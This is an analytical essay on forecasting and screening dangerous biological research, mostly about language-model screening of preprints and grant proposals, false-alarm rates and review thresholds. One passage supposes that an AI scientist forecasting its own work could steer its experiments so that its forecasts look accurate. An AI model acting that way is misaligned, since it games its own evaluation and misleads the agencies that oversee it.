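In 1895, before anyone had discovered radioactivity, nobody could have asked how likely an atomic bomb was, because the necessary concepts did not exist. This is the situation that MacIntyre describes. By 1914 H. G. Wells could write a novel, *The World Set Free*, in which atomic bombs destroy cities. He predicted the right kind of harm, although his physics was wrong and his bombs go on exploding for days. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that if some element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, the reaction could spread through the material and release enormous energy.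 He applied for a patent in 1934 without knowing which element would work, more than four years before chemists in Berlin split uranium. He later had the British Admiralty keep the patent secret because he feared what others might build.

Szilard's case is weak evidence of how reliable such forecasts are, because nobody keeps a list of the physicists whose alarming ideas came to nothing. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed useful power from atoms as "moonshine" in 1933, so an official who consulted him would have heard no warning. But the case does show that someone could forecast a discovery's arrival and harm before knowing its content. Szilard applied for his patent eleven years before the bombing of Hiroshima. MacIntyre's argument implies that nobody can give a warning before the concepts exist, but it does not rule out warnings after that.

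The philosophers are largely right, then, that the full content of a discovery can't be predicted, at least where describing the discovery amounts to making it. This is a small loss for a funding agency, which can decide whether to fund work on a dangerous virus without having a recipe for it. A forecaster that supplied the recipe would have created the hazard. Reviewers do need some content, such as whether existing drugs would still work, but they can ask for that in general terms.

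Neither argument rules out forecasts of arrival, provided someone can state the problem today. Such forecasts can still be bad for ordinary reasons, as decades of optimism about fusion power have shown. Popper distinguished laws from trends, which can stop when their causes change. A ten-year fall in the cost of a laboratory technique is a trend, and a forecaster who simply extrapolates it will not foresee its end. Only tests can show how accurate forecasts of arrival are in practice.

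The class of harm is often the easiest to state in advance, because people can define it by its effects. The July 2026 policy, for example, lists outcomes such as greater transmissibility or resistance to treatment without saying how a study might produce them. Such a list will miss any harm that depends on a concept nobody has yet. A forecaster could add an "other" category and estimate its probability from how often new kinds of danger appeared in past decades. That estimate might persuade a government to keep some money and expertise in reserve, but an agency couldn't use it to decide which grants to refuse.

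The amount of harm is harder to predict than the type of harm, because it also depends on later discoveries. Malthus expected a catastrophe and did not foresee the advances that prevented it. An estimate of 10 million deaths from an altered virus depends on assumptions about which vaccines and drugs will exist when the virus escapes. Later work can also make an earlier result more dangerous. James Chadwick's discovery of the neutron in 1932 gave little reason for alarm by itself, but Szilard's idea of a nuclear chain reaction depended on it.

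### When the forecaster also does the research

Much of Popper's argument doesn't apply when the predictor is separate from the researcher, but that separation may not last. An AI scientist is a system that carries out most steps of a research project, from hypothesis to analysis. (Bengio's proposed Scientist AI, despite the name, would only explain and predict.) If an agency asks an AI scientist where its own next project will lead, the system is in the position Popper described, because to give the full answer it would have to do the thinking that produces the result.

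An AI system could still give a rough forecast, much as a mathematician can guess that a problem will take her a month. The forecast is useful only if it takes far less work than the research. Otherwise the agency might as well have the system do the research in isolation and observe the result instead of predicting it.

The track record of an AI scientist that forecasts its own research would also be hard to interpret. When a university team applies for a grant, the agency can review the forecast before the work goes ahead. An AI scientist that forecasts a 5% chance of a dangerous result and then chooses its own experiments can steer away from that result or towards it, so a good score might reflect its control over the outcome as much as its foresight. An agency could avoid this by fixing the research plan before asking for the forecast, but the system would then lose some of the flexibility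 that makes it useful.

The strict argument about self-prediction does not apply when an AI system forecasts the work of a more capable successor, because the successor is a separate system. But the older system has to foresee the results of one that may understand the subject better than it does. There may also be little time to debate its warnings. An AI scientist that finishes a project in a week leaves only a few days, much less than a three-year grant allows.

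Using one model for forecasting and a different one for research answers Popper's objection, but the two may share blind spots because developers train many models on much the same text. If they do, the forecasting model would probably miss the same experimental results that the research model fails to predict, and an agency most needs a warning about those results.

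## Screening proposals and manuscripts with language models

The class of harm is usually the easiest part of a forecast to write down in advance, and a language model can compare any text with a written description. Screening is therefore the easiest of the three jobs for AI to try today. Researchers have screened biology preprints (papers posted online before peer review) this way. Funders have tried similar tools for sorting grant proposals by quality or fit with a funding call, but none appears to have published a test of whether a language model can detect danger in proposals.

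### The steps of a screening pipeline

Suppose the agency wants to screen the university team's plan to compare altered versions of a farm-animal virus, along with thousands of other proposals. It first has to choose which text to give the model. A title and abstract are short and easy to get. The methods section is much longer, but it describes what the team will do to the virus.

Many pipelines then apply a keyword filter, which keeps documents containing certain words, such as the names of dangerous viruses, and drops the rest. This leaves the language model fewer documents to read, but the model can't flag anything the filter dropped. If, hypothetically, the filter keeps 80% of the dangerous proposals and the model flags 80% of the dangerous ones it receives, the pipeline finds only 64% of them. An agency could instead run both on every document and refer whatever either one flags. That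 would find 96% if the two made their mistakes independently, but it would also raise more false alarms. The main reason to filter first is cost, which is becoming less of a concern. In a comparison cited in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026), the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, cost 1/25 as much per abstract as GPT-5.2.

Next, the language model scores each remaining document against a rubric, which is a list of criteria with a description of what each score means. Developers can put the whole rubric in one prompt, turn it into a checklist or split each criterion into smaller questions. RAND has tested five such methods for automated grading. Developers must also decide what the score measures, such as how bad the harm would be, how likely it is, or only how clearly the text describes a certain kind of work. These are easy to confuse when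 they are all scored from 0 to 5.

A language model can give the same document different scores in different runs, because it picks its words partly at random. Developers therefore run it several times, often with the criteria in a different order, and average the results. With a cut-off of 3, a proposal that scored 2, 3 and 4 would go to an expert, but one that scored 2, 3 and 3 would not. If the agency used the highest score instead of the average, it would refer both. Averaging reduces the effect of chance, but it can't remove a mistake that the model makes every time.

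Reviewers then read every document that passes the cut-off, so the cut-off determines their workload. The agency also has to decide whether reviewers see the model's score before forming their own opinion. It should give them a random sample of unflagged documents as well, because otherwise nobody will find out what the pipeline misses. The optional audits in the July 2026 policy could supply that sample.

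### A trial on biology preprints

In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a pipeline of this kind on bioRxiv, the main preprint server for biology. Authors can post there without journal review, although journals' checks for dual-use research are weak too. Between 2017 and 2019, some journals tried a reporting form on which they only asked authors to describe any oversight in a free-text box.

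The researchers collected 52,713 English-language preprints from 2024 and 2025 and used only the titles and abstracts. They filtered these by keyword, using terms from the 2024 US rules and from a control list kept by the Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate export controls against chemical and biological weapons. The filter kept 2,361 preprints (4.5%), and the researchers gave the 1,000 most recent of these to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that was more than a year old when the study appeared in May 2026.

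GPT-4.1 scored each title and abstract from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine describe dual-use research of concern and three describe work on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The researchers wrote the other five to pick out technical detail that might help someone misuse an agent. They ran the model three times, reordered the criteria each time, and flagged a preprint if its average on any criterion was at least 3. Of the 1,000 preprints, 232 were flagged. Among those, 114 reached the cut-off on a dual-use criterion, 142 on a pandemic criterion and 53 on a technical-detail criterion, and 13 reached it on all three kinds.

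Sharma and colleagues' rubric measures how clearly an abstract shows a certain kind of work. A 5 means "explicit, unambiguous direct evidence" of the criterion, however small the possible harm. The results therefore do not show that almost a quarter of these papers were dangerous, and the researchers do not claim that they do. In an example from the model's instructions, a study of how existing H5N1 strains spread between hamsters gets a 3 for enhancement because differences in transmission imply that the virus could adapt. By that standard, a paper can reach the cut-off for enhancing a virus even if the researchers altered no virus. The scores could help a reviewer decide where to look, but a funding agency couldn't treat them as probabilities of harm. The researchers suggest a modest use of this kind, in which university biosafety committees would rank submissions by score so that experts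 read the highest first.

To check that the pipeline did not score everything highly, they assembled two control sets of 500 papers each. One was a random sample of the bioRxiv preprints that the filter had dropped, and it averaged 0.020 across all criteria. The other came from a server that mostly carries physics, mathematics and computer science, and it averaged 0.001. The 1,000 papers that passed the filter averaged 1.162 with GPT-4.1. So the pipeline can distinguish papers about dangerous pathogens from other papers, but this is an easy test. A funder needs to distinguish a dangerous study of H5N1 from a harmless one, and the controls contain no such pairs.

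The filter may have missed preprints that deserved a flag, even though those it dropped had a low average score. The 500 papers have 17 scores each, or 8,500 in total, so an average of 0.020 means the scores add up to 170 points. Those could be 170 scores of 1, or they could include several papers that scored 3. If even one in 500 of the dropped preprints deserved a flag, the filter lost about 100 such papers across the whole collection.

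The researchers measured the consistency of the three runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff recommends at least 0.80 for reliable conclusions and 0.67 for tentative ones. GPT-4.1's values ranged from 0.33 to just under 0.80, and eight of the 17 criteria reached 0.67. The two lowest values were for technical-detail criteria. Some labels differ between the paper's figures and its table of alphas, so it is hard to tell which kinds of danger the model scored most consistently. Alpha here also measures only the model's agreement with itself, so a model that misread the abstracts in the same way in all three runs would still score 1.

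Sharma and colleagues also ran gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, on the same 1,000 papers. Its average score was 0.19, about a sixth of GPT-4.1's. They report that it had ten criteria at 0.67 or above, but their table shows only five. An agency that switched models but kept the same cut-off would probably get a very different number of flags. The study has no large set of human ratings to compare the models with, so we can't tell which is more accurate. The researchers acknowledge this and plan to check the scores against expert-labelled papers.

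### Trials by research funders

Funders do have human decisions to compare a screen with, although those decisions were made to answer a different question. In *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding*, Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a keyword method and a language model, which they do not name, would keep the 323 proposals that a committee had selected for the next round from 959 proposals to a national programme in India. The keyword method kept 255 of the 323, a recall of 79%, and the language model kept 148, or 46%. The language model also let through slightly fewer of the rejected proposals, 96 against the keyword method's 115.

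This is a bad result for the language model, but it is weaker evidence about language models in general than it seems. The model saw only each proposal's objectives and had to answer yes or no. To make the filter conservative, the researchers also added fixed rules that excluded any proposal containing certain out-of-scope phrases. They had written the keyword list by hand to match the programme's priorities and describe no separate test set, so the list may work better on these 959 proposals than on next year's. The study tested how well each method judged fit to a funding call, and a method that does this well can still be useless for finding hazards.

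The result is still a useful warning about instructions. For both kinds of screen, the more serious mistake is failing to refer a proposal that an expert should have seen. A funder that tells a model to leave out doubtful proposals will lose good science, and a hazard screen that clears them will miss dangerous work, so the hazard screen's instructions should tell the model to refer anything it is unsure about. Nagarajappa and colleagues stress another advantage of keywords, that an auditor can trace each decision to a particular word. A language model can give a reason for its answer, but nobody can be sure that this reason produced the answer.

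People who write literature reviews also have to sort thousands of abstracts, and they have tested language models for this more often than funders have. In one study cited in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, GPT-4 sorted 91% of papers correctly, but it kept only 76% of those that belonged in the review. Models seem to do well as second readers. In *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026), researchers compared models' decisions with their own and found human mistakes that could have excluded relevant studies. This supports having a model reread the proposals whose investigators report no concern.

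The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large Spanish charity, has used language models to screen proposals in real funding decisions. According to *AI-assisted pre-screening of biomedical research proposals*, by Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, the Foundation wanted to spare its roughly 200 outside reviewers from reading proposals with little chance of success. It trained three models on the full text of past proposals and their review scores. Each model sorts a new proposal into one of three classes, and the system suggests removing it only if all three put it in the bottom class. Two experienced reviewers then check each proposal suggested for removal, and either can keep it in the competition.

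In a trial for the 2022 call, the Foundation ran the screen alongside its normal process without acting on the results. The models flagged 116 of 546 proposals. The reviewers chose to keep 30 of these, none of which reached the final interviews in the normal process. But they also agreed to remove one flagged proposal that went on to win funding. In 2023 the screen took effect and flagged 98 of 493 proposals. The reviewers removed 63 and kept 35, of which one reached the interviews and none won funding. The Foundation discovered the 2022 mistake only because the normal process was still running, which is a good reason to test any hazard screen in parallel before relying on it.

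The reviewers worried that knowing a proposal had failed an automated screen made them less neutral. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues accept that a reviewer has an incentive to agree with the algorithm, since she then doesn't have to justify her own decision. They also object that applicants have no way to appeal. Stanford's *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a funder there that tried a different order. It ran its selection as usual and didn't show decision-makers the AI reports until just before the final shortlisting ended. The reports contained points that the human reviewers had missed. That order would suit hazard review, because an expert who has already written down her judgment can't simply copy the model's.

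The "la Caixa" models compare new proposals with old ones, so they may reject unusually original work. The funded project that the screen would have removed was unlike the Foundation's usual winners. In a hazard screen, this weakness would mean missing dangers, because a model trained on past dangerous research could flag similar work but clear something new. A hazard screen would also have far fewer examples to learn from. The Foundation receives hundreds of applications a year for its health programme, but it couldn't extend the screen to its innovation programme because it had too little data and the proposals varied too much in structure.

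### Whether different models agree

An agency that uses several models to avoid the quirks of one may get conflicting scores. When three models scored the same proposals in *Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 tended to give the highest scores and Gemini 2.5 Pro the lowest, with Grok-3 in between. Whether a proposal passed a fixed cut-off could therefore depend on which model scored it. The researchers concluded that language models cannot yet act as fair or reliable judges.

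If one model is simply stricter than another, an agency can give each its own cut-off. Separate cut-offs don't help when models disagree about which proposals are worse, and knowing which model is stricter overall doesn't show whether they also disagree in this way. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) gives some evidence of such disagreement among Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, which judged research plans. Their agreement on subjective criteria, such as whether a plan had overlooked any flaws, was below 0.35 on Cohen's kappa, which, like alpha, is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. When the models chose the better of two plans outside machine learning, kappa was only 0.04 to 0.12 for some pairs of models that included Claude. Judging danger is probably closer to looking for overlooked flaws than to checking for a stated fact, because the reviewer has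 to think of a use that the investigator never mentions.

Newer models look better in two other studies, which measured proposal quality. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a second model agreed with the first on 86% of the comparisons where the first gave the same verdict whichever proposal came first. Agreement among the human annotators was low, with an alpha of 0.238. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts scored 50 proposals, and their scores had a correlation of 0.56. The three best models' scores had correlations of 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average. On quality, these models therefore agree with experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, which is not very well.

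The same study found that some models favour proposals written by models from their own family. Many applicants now draft their proposals with AI, so a hazard screen might be too lenient towards text from a related model. An agency could reduce this bias by using models from different developers. Their agreement would still be weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts, since the models may miss the same hazards.

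### What the screen never reads

An abstract gives a study's question and main result but usually omits the procedures, supplementary files and computer code. A reviewer would check these to learn which changes the team made to a virus and how much of the work someone else could repeat. Sharma and colleagues therefore plan to extend their pipeline to full texts. But more text may not by itself improve decisions. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* cites tests in which accuracy fell when models read abstracts instead of titles, and others in which accuracy on full texts ranged from 82% to 96%.

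Authors can also change their wording. *GrantCheck* describes an AI tool that helps American applicants avoid terms that have become politically risky, such as those related to diversity, gender identity and climate change. The tool doesn't deal with hazards, but it shows how quickly people adapt once they believe that certain words cause trouble. If researchers learned that a phrase led to a three-month review, many would avoid it without thinking of this as deception. A keyword filter is especially vulnerable because changing one word can remove a document from the pipeline. A language model should cope better with rewording, but the preprint study didn't test this. An agency could test it by rewording flagged abstracts without changing the science and counting how many the pipeline still flags.

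Carbonell Cortés and colleagues considered whether applicants might game their screen and concluded that this would do little harm, because peer reviewers would reject a nonsensical proposal that got through. Peer review gives less protection when the screen is for hazards, because the outside reviewers may judge only scientific merit. A dangerous proposal that passes the screen might then never be read by anyone whose job is to look for danger.

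Wording also changes when nobody is trying to hide anything. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) reports on a Northwestern University study of 5,700 confidential proposals and 131,000 awards. Proposals written with heavy use of language models were less distinct from recently funded projects. The study didn't examine whether the research was dangerous, but it suggests that a screen that searches for unusual text will find less to flag as more people write with AI.

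A filter based on a list can also miss new hazards, because they are not on the list. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), the July 2026 policy replaced a mainly list-based approach with one based on risk, so it could now cover research on any biological agent. Wain-Hobson points out that a footnote extends the ban to creating mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Some scientists fear that immune systems would fail to recognise them. The keyword list that Sharma and colleagues published contains pathogens, toxins and chemical agents, but no mirror organisms. GPT-4.1 might well have flagged a paper on them, since one of its criteria covers new kinds of pathogen. But unless the abstract also named something on the list, the filter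 would have dropped the paper before it reached GPT-4.1.

Developers could fix this by dropping the filter and scoring every document by the outcomes in the policy, but they would still need examples with known answers to test the model. Experts may not be able to supply them. In *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (2025), researchers asked 18 experienced reviewers to rate the risk of four student projects. None of the projects involved a listed agent or outcome, so US rules would not have required a formal review, but a separate group of experts had thought them concerning enough to deserve one. Between eight and eleven reviewers rated each project, and on some projects their answers covered four of the five possible ratings. Before using those ratings as correct answers, a developer would have to decide which experts to believe.

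## Rare dangers, false alarms and where to set the threshold

Even if experts agreed on which proposals are dangerous, and a developer built a screen that matched their verdicts almost every time, most of its alarms would still be false because so few proposals are dangerous.

### Why most alarms would be false

Precision is the share of flagged proposals that are truly dangerous. It depends on the base rate (the share of all proposals that are truly dangerous), on sensitivity (the share of dangerous proposals that the screen flags) and on specificity (the share of harmless ones that it leaves unflagged):

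Precision = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [(base rate × sensitivity) + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)]

The top line counts true alarms, and the bottom line counts all alarms, true and false.

Suppose an agency receives 50,000 proposals, of which five are dangerous. Its screen has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, which would be very good for such a hard judgment. On average, the screen flags 4.5 of the five dangerous proposals and 1% of the 49,995 harmless ones, which is about 500. Its precision is therefore about 0.9%, meaning that about one in 112 flagged proposals is dangerous.

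Raising the sensitivity barely helps. A screen that caught all five dangerous proposals would still have a precision of only 1%, because the 500 false alarms would remain. For half the alarms to be true, the screen could flag only about one harmless proposal in 11,000. To be 95% sure that a screen was that good, a developer would have to run it on about 33,000 proposals known to be harmless without a false alarm.

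### Adding a second review

The usual remedy is to have experts review whatever the screen flags more carefully. Suppose they read the 500 or so flagged proposals with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and their mistakes are independent of the screen's. About four dangerous proposals and 25 harmless ones would still be flagged, so precision rises to 14%. But the screen and the experts together catch only 81% of the dangerous proposals, because each misses some.

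Journals already screen manuscripts in stages. According to Gordon, Casini and colleagues (2023), in *Biorisk Management Case Study*, the journals of the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) search every manuscript for worrying keywords, including the names of agents on a government list, and staff go through a set of questions about possible misuse. If either check raises a concern, the editor-in-chief reviews the manuscript and may consult a committee that includes current and former members of the US government's biosecurity advisory board. The US rules of 2012 also worked in stages, as Patterson of the NIH showed in the presentation *Dual Use Research of Concern* (2012). Officials first checked whether a project used one of 15 listed agents, then whether it might produce one of seven listed effects. If it met both conditions, they judged whether someone could directly misuse the results.

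The jump from 0.9% to 14% depends on the experts' mistakes being independent of the screen's, which is unlikely. The 500 harmless proposals that the screen flags are the ones that look most dangerous, such as vaccine studies that use a deadly virus, and what misled the screen may also mislead the experts. The experts might wrongly flag 5% of all harmless proposals but half of these 500.

| Proposals remaining | Dangerous | Harmless | Precision |
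|---|---|---|---|
| All proposals | 5 | 49,995 | 0.01% |
| After the AI screen | 4.5 | 500 | 0.9% |
| After the experts, if their mistakes are independent | 4 | 25 | 14% |
| After the experts, if half the false alarms also mislead them | 4 | 250 | 1.6% |

Some dangers also go undetected because reviewers share blind spots, and the investigator isn't the only person with a reason to clear her work. The security scholar Elisa Harris (2016) told a National Academies committee that journal editors dislike restricting publication, and that members of a university committee may not want to obstruct a colleague who could later obstruct them. Another reviewer with the same kind of interest therefore adds less protection than one would calculate by assuming that reviewers err independently. An AI screen doesn't have these career interests, so it may miss different dangers.

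### How often reviewers have raised a concern

The invented base rate of one in 10,000 should be compared with real records. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, by the sociologist Brian Rappert (2014), has the best collection. In a sample of 16,000 manuscripts submitted to ASM journals after 2003, editors sent three for extra biosecurity review, or about one in 5,300. The Nature Publishing Group received 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008. Its editors identified 28 with potential for misuse, about one in 2,600, and rejected none of them for that reason. The Wellcome Trust, a large British research charity, picked out three grant applications up to the end of 2006 and two more between 2009 and early 2014.

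Later records are similar. Gordon and colleagues report that by 2023, ASM journals had never rejected or cut a manuscript over such concerns, though they had published some with an accompanying editorial. Harris found that the government had asked its advisory board to review only six manuscripts in more than a decade. According to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), the editor of *Nature* counted six manuscripts, all from 2015 and 2016, that had needed a technical assessment of their risks.

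The share is higher where the work is closer to dangerous pathogens. According to presentation slides from NIAID, the branch of the NIH that funds research on infectious diseases, projects involving dual-use research of concern made up less than 0.3% of its 2015 budget. Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues, in *Discerning Dangerous Gain of Function*, started with nearly 20,100 papers whose title or abstract mentioned "gain of function". After several rounds of checks by software and people, 145 of them, or 0.7%, seemed to involve the dangerous kind. More than 40% of the articles on dangerous work were reviews or policy papers that reported no experiments.

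If each of these shares were the true base rate, the screen with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would have the following precision:

| Record | Share that raised concern | Precision of the same screen |
|---|---|---|
| Invented agency | 0.01% | 0.9% |
| ASM manuscripts | 0.02% | 1.7% |
| Nature Publishing Group submissions | 0.04% | 3.3% |
| NIAID budget, upper limit | 0.3% | 21% |
| Papers that mention "gain of function" | 0.7% | 40% |

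Screening only a narrow field such as pathogen research seems sensible but would probably lower specificity, because the harmless proposals in that field look more like the dangerous ones. It would also miss dangerous research outside the field. Godbold and colleagues found that most research that could count as dangerous does not use the term "gain of function".

These shares measure how often reviewers became concerned, so they aren't really base rates of dangerous research. They could overstate the danger, since editors published nearly everything they worried about, or understate it, because few people were looking. In a survey that Harris cites, only 11 of 127 editors had any experience of biosecurity review. *One Study, Two Paths* reports another survey, in which 5.8% of 155 life-science journals had reviewed a dual-use manuscript in the previous five years. One editor had handled such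 manuscripts without having heard the term "dual use". Rappert finds the small numbers remarkable because the United States had spent billions of dollars since 2001 on biodefence research, the kind most likely to raise concern.

The ASM figures do put an upper limit on false alarms. Even if all three concerns were mistaken, editors raised a false alarm on only about one manuscript in 5,300, against one in 100 for the invented screen. This lower rate doesn't show that human reviewers are better, since editors who never raised any concern would have had no false alarms at all. Without knowing how many dangerous manuscripts the editors missed, we can't tell whether they were careful or inattentive.

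In the one large trial of AI screening, GPT-4.1 flagged 232 of the 1,000 newest bioRxiv preprints that had passed a keyword filter. If it flagged the same share of all 2,361 that passed, it would flag about 550, or 1% of the 52,713 preprints in the collection. That is roughly 27 times the rate at which the Nature Publishing Group's editors raised concern.

The projection is rough. The 1,000 preprints were the most recent ones, and topics change over time. Even with a random sample, chance alone could put the total anywhere from about 500 to 600 flags. The projection also leaves out any flags from preprints that the filter dropped. The total depends heavily on the model too, since the open model in the same study gave much lower scores. Sharma and colleagues say their pipeline puts throughput before precision. If bioRxiv had the invented base rate, only about five of its preprints would be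 dangerous, so fewer than one flag in 100 could be correct. Still, 550 flags over two years is about one per working day, which a few experts could read.

### When a review is worth its cost

Whether a precision of 0.9% is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. An agency should review a proposal when the harm it can expect to avert exceeds the cost of the review:

Chance of disaster × share of the loss that a review averts × size of the loss > cost of the review

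Dividing both sides by the averted loss gives the threshold, the lowest chance of disaster that justifies a review. Suppose a review costs $5,000 and would on average avert 10% of a $1 billion loss, or $100 million. The threshold is then 5,000 ÷ 100,000,000, or 5 in 100,000.

The chance in this formula is the chance that a proposal will lead to a disaster, and most dangerous proposals never will. Suppose one in 100 of them would. A proposal picked at random from the 50,000 then has a chance of 0.1 in 100,000, far below the threshold, while a flagged proposal has a chance of about 9 in 100,000, which is above it. Reviewing the flagged proposals would cost about $2.5 million and avert an expected $4.5 million of harm. Reviewing all 50,000 would cost $250 million and avert only $5 million. So a screen can pay for itself even if more than 99% of its flags are false alarms, as long as each one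 takes only a few hours of an expert's time.

The conclusion depends heavily on the invented numbers. If only one dangerous proposal in 1,000 would lead to disaster, the reviews would avert less than half a million dollars of harm and wouldn't be worth the money. The 9 in 100,000 is also an average over all the flagged proposals, and those that barely reached the cut-off probably have a lower chance of disaster than those with the highest scores. Even if the flagged proposals are worth reviewing as a group, an agency choosing the cut-off needs to know whether the lowest-scoring one is worth reviewing. That requires turning the model's scores into probabilities, and with so few known dangerous cases to learn from, any conversion will be partly a guess.

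A ban costs much more than a review because society loses whatever the research would have achieved. Suppose the research is worth $5 million and refusing the grant averts 40% of the loss, since other laboratories may reach the same result anyway. The threshold for a ban is then $5 million divided by $400 million, or 1.25%, which is 250 times the threshold for a review. But a review would already have averted 10% of the loss, so the ban averts only another 30%, which raises its threshold to about 1.7%.

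In the invented case, a proposal flagged by both the screen and the independent experts has about a 0.14% chance of leading to disaster. This is easily high enough to justify a full assessment or stricter laboratory precautions, but far too low to justify a ban. To ban the study, the agency would need more evidence about that particular proposal. The July 2026 policy also sets a lower threshold for review than for a ban, but it uses words instead of numbers. A study that "could" produce a listed outcome goes to outside review, while the ban requires at least a substantial risk of one. But these words refer to the chance of a laboratory result, which can be high even when the chance of a disaster is tiny.

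### When the possible harm is enormous

This way of setting thresholds seems to stop working when the harm is large enough. If the disaster would cost $10 trillion instead of $1 billion, the threshold for a $5,000 review falls to 5 in a billion. Nobody can say that an ordinary biology study is less likely than that to contribute to a catastrophe, so the rule appears to flag everything.

At the cheapest stage of review, an agency that fears very large disasters should have a language model read every proposal, which costs a tiny fraction of what an expert would charge.

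Experts' time is limited, so each proposal they read takes the place of another. If a panel can read 500 proposals a year, it should read the 500 with the highest expected harm. Multiplying every estimate of harm by 10,000 leaves that list unchanged. The higher estimates may be a good reason to hire more experts, but they aren't a reason to treat all proposals alike. Probability estimates of a few in a billion can't help with the ranking either, because no forecaster has the evidence to tell 4 in a billion from 6 in a billion.

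Applying the same reasoning to bans would stop nearly all research only if the agency counted tiny chances of harm and ignored tiny chances of benefit. A study of how viruses adapt may have a tiny chance of helping to prevent a $10 trillion pandemic. Without specific evidence about the study, both chances are guesses, and a guess about harm is not a good reason to ban it.

Sometimes there is specific evidence of danger. At a National Academies workshop, the microbiologists Michael Imperiale and David Relman argued that nobody should deliberately try to produce a form of HIV that spreads through the air, because the risk could be high and there would be no benefit. The formula gives the same result, since the threshold for a ban is zero when society loses nothing by banning a study. The objection therefore has some force against a small number of proposals, where someone can describe a route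 to an extreme harm and nobody can describe a matching benefit.

### What false alarms cost

The $5,000 in the example covers only the reviewers' time. False alarms have other costs, and including them can change which proposals deserve a review.

One is alarm fatigue, the tendency of people to stop taking warnings seriously when most of them are false. An expert who dismissed every flag from the invented screen without reading the proposal would be right more than 99% of the time. She might never learn of her mistakes, because a dangerous study can go for years without causing harm. Other kinds of screening give reason to worry. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for tools, much as airport staff search luggage for weapons. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100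 did. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of computer warnings about drug safety, often with good reason.

The flagged proposals in the invented case contain almost the same share of true dangers as Wolfe's hardest condition, though reading a proposal is different from searching an image. If that rarity lowered the experts' sensitivity from 90% to 70%, they would catch about three of the five dangerous proposals instead of four. The agency could partly prevent this by mixing in proposals that it already knows to be worrying. With 25 of these among the 500, about one flagged proposal in 18 would be a real or planted danger, and the agency would also learn how many of the planted ones the experts miss.

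False alarms also delay research. If all 500 flagged proposals waited 90 days for the outside panel, the delays would total more than 120 years, and only four or five of the proposals would be dangerous. In a 2023 letter, *ASM Responds to White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*, the American Society for Microbiology asked for decisions within 30 days and warned that slow reviews would restrict research as much as a ban. It estimated that "much less" than 1% of pathogen projects need extra oversight. The society represents the scientists whom the rules would affect and gave no data for the estimate, but the records above are consistent with it.

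Official clearance systems can fall behind. Perkel's *'Select agent' clearances delayed* reported on American security rules for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens and toxins. As the deadline approached, agencies had finished only about half of the inspections, and a scientific society warned that biodefence research might have to wait. Officials replied that they were dealing with the problem. The report doesn't show how much research the backlog held up.

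Suppose a three-month delay costs each project $20,000. The full cost of a review is then $25,000, and the threshold rises from 5 to 25 in 100,000, so the flagged proposals, at about 9 in 100,000, no longer qualify. The agency can instead have an expert look quickly at each flagged proposal while the application goes ahead, and delay only the 29 or so that still look worrying. Those have a chance of about 140 in 100,000, well above the new threshold. But if the expert makes mostly the same mistakes as the screen, about 250 proposals will remain, and their average chance of 16 in 100,000 will be too low to justify the delay.

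Researchers may also respond to the rules by changing what they study or where they work. Patterson listed the worry that oversight would stigmatise some fields and put off new scientists. The editor of *Nature* told the National Academies committee that delays and uncertainty over publishing could discourage young researchers, and the American Society for Microbiology warned that strict American rules could push work to countries with weaker safety standards. These people know the field, but they were making predictions and did not measure the effect.

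Harris knew of only two manuscripts that journals had rejected because editors and authors couldn't agree on removing sensitive details. One described a way for the smallpox virus to evade diagnostic tests, and its author published it elsewhere. Two cases can't establish a rate, but the smallpox case shows that one institution's refusal may not stop a result from being published.

If banned research often continues elsewhere, a ban averts less harm, so the threshold for imposing one should be higher. In the earlier example, a ban that averted only 10% of the loss, instead of 40%, would be justified only if the chance of disaster were at least 5%. If the work moved to a laboratory with worse safety, the ban could increase the danger, and then no probability of disaster would justify it.

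## Expert horizon scans and how often they were right

Horizon scanning is a structured search for early signs of developments that few people have noticed, and it starts before there is a proposal to screen. Panels of experts have used it for years to warn governments about new threats. In a few cases, researchers have checked a decade later to see what came true. These checks are a rare record of how well people foresee hazards, and an AI system that scans for hazards should be able to beat that record.

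### How a scan works

The usual procedure comes from conservation science, where a group of researchers has published a scan every year since 2009. *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice* (Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland, 2024) describes the steps. About 25 experts spend several months reading papers, reports and websites, and each anonymously submits short summaries of two to five issues that seem new, plausible and potentially important. A facilitator circulates the summaries, and each expert scores them privately. The highest-scoring issues, about twice as many as the final list needs, go forward. Each expert then investigates around five of these that others submitted, usually outside their own specialty, because newcomers to a topic have fewer preconceptions. At a workshop, the group discusses every issue without knowing who proposed it, then scores them all privately again.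 The top 15 make the published list.

This is a form of the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous judgments, hear one another's reasons and judge again. Private scoring makes it harder for one eminent professor to sway the group, and the discussion lets participants point out when a "new" issue is an old one under another name.

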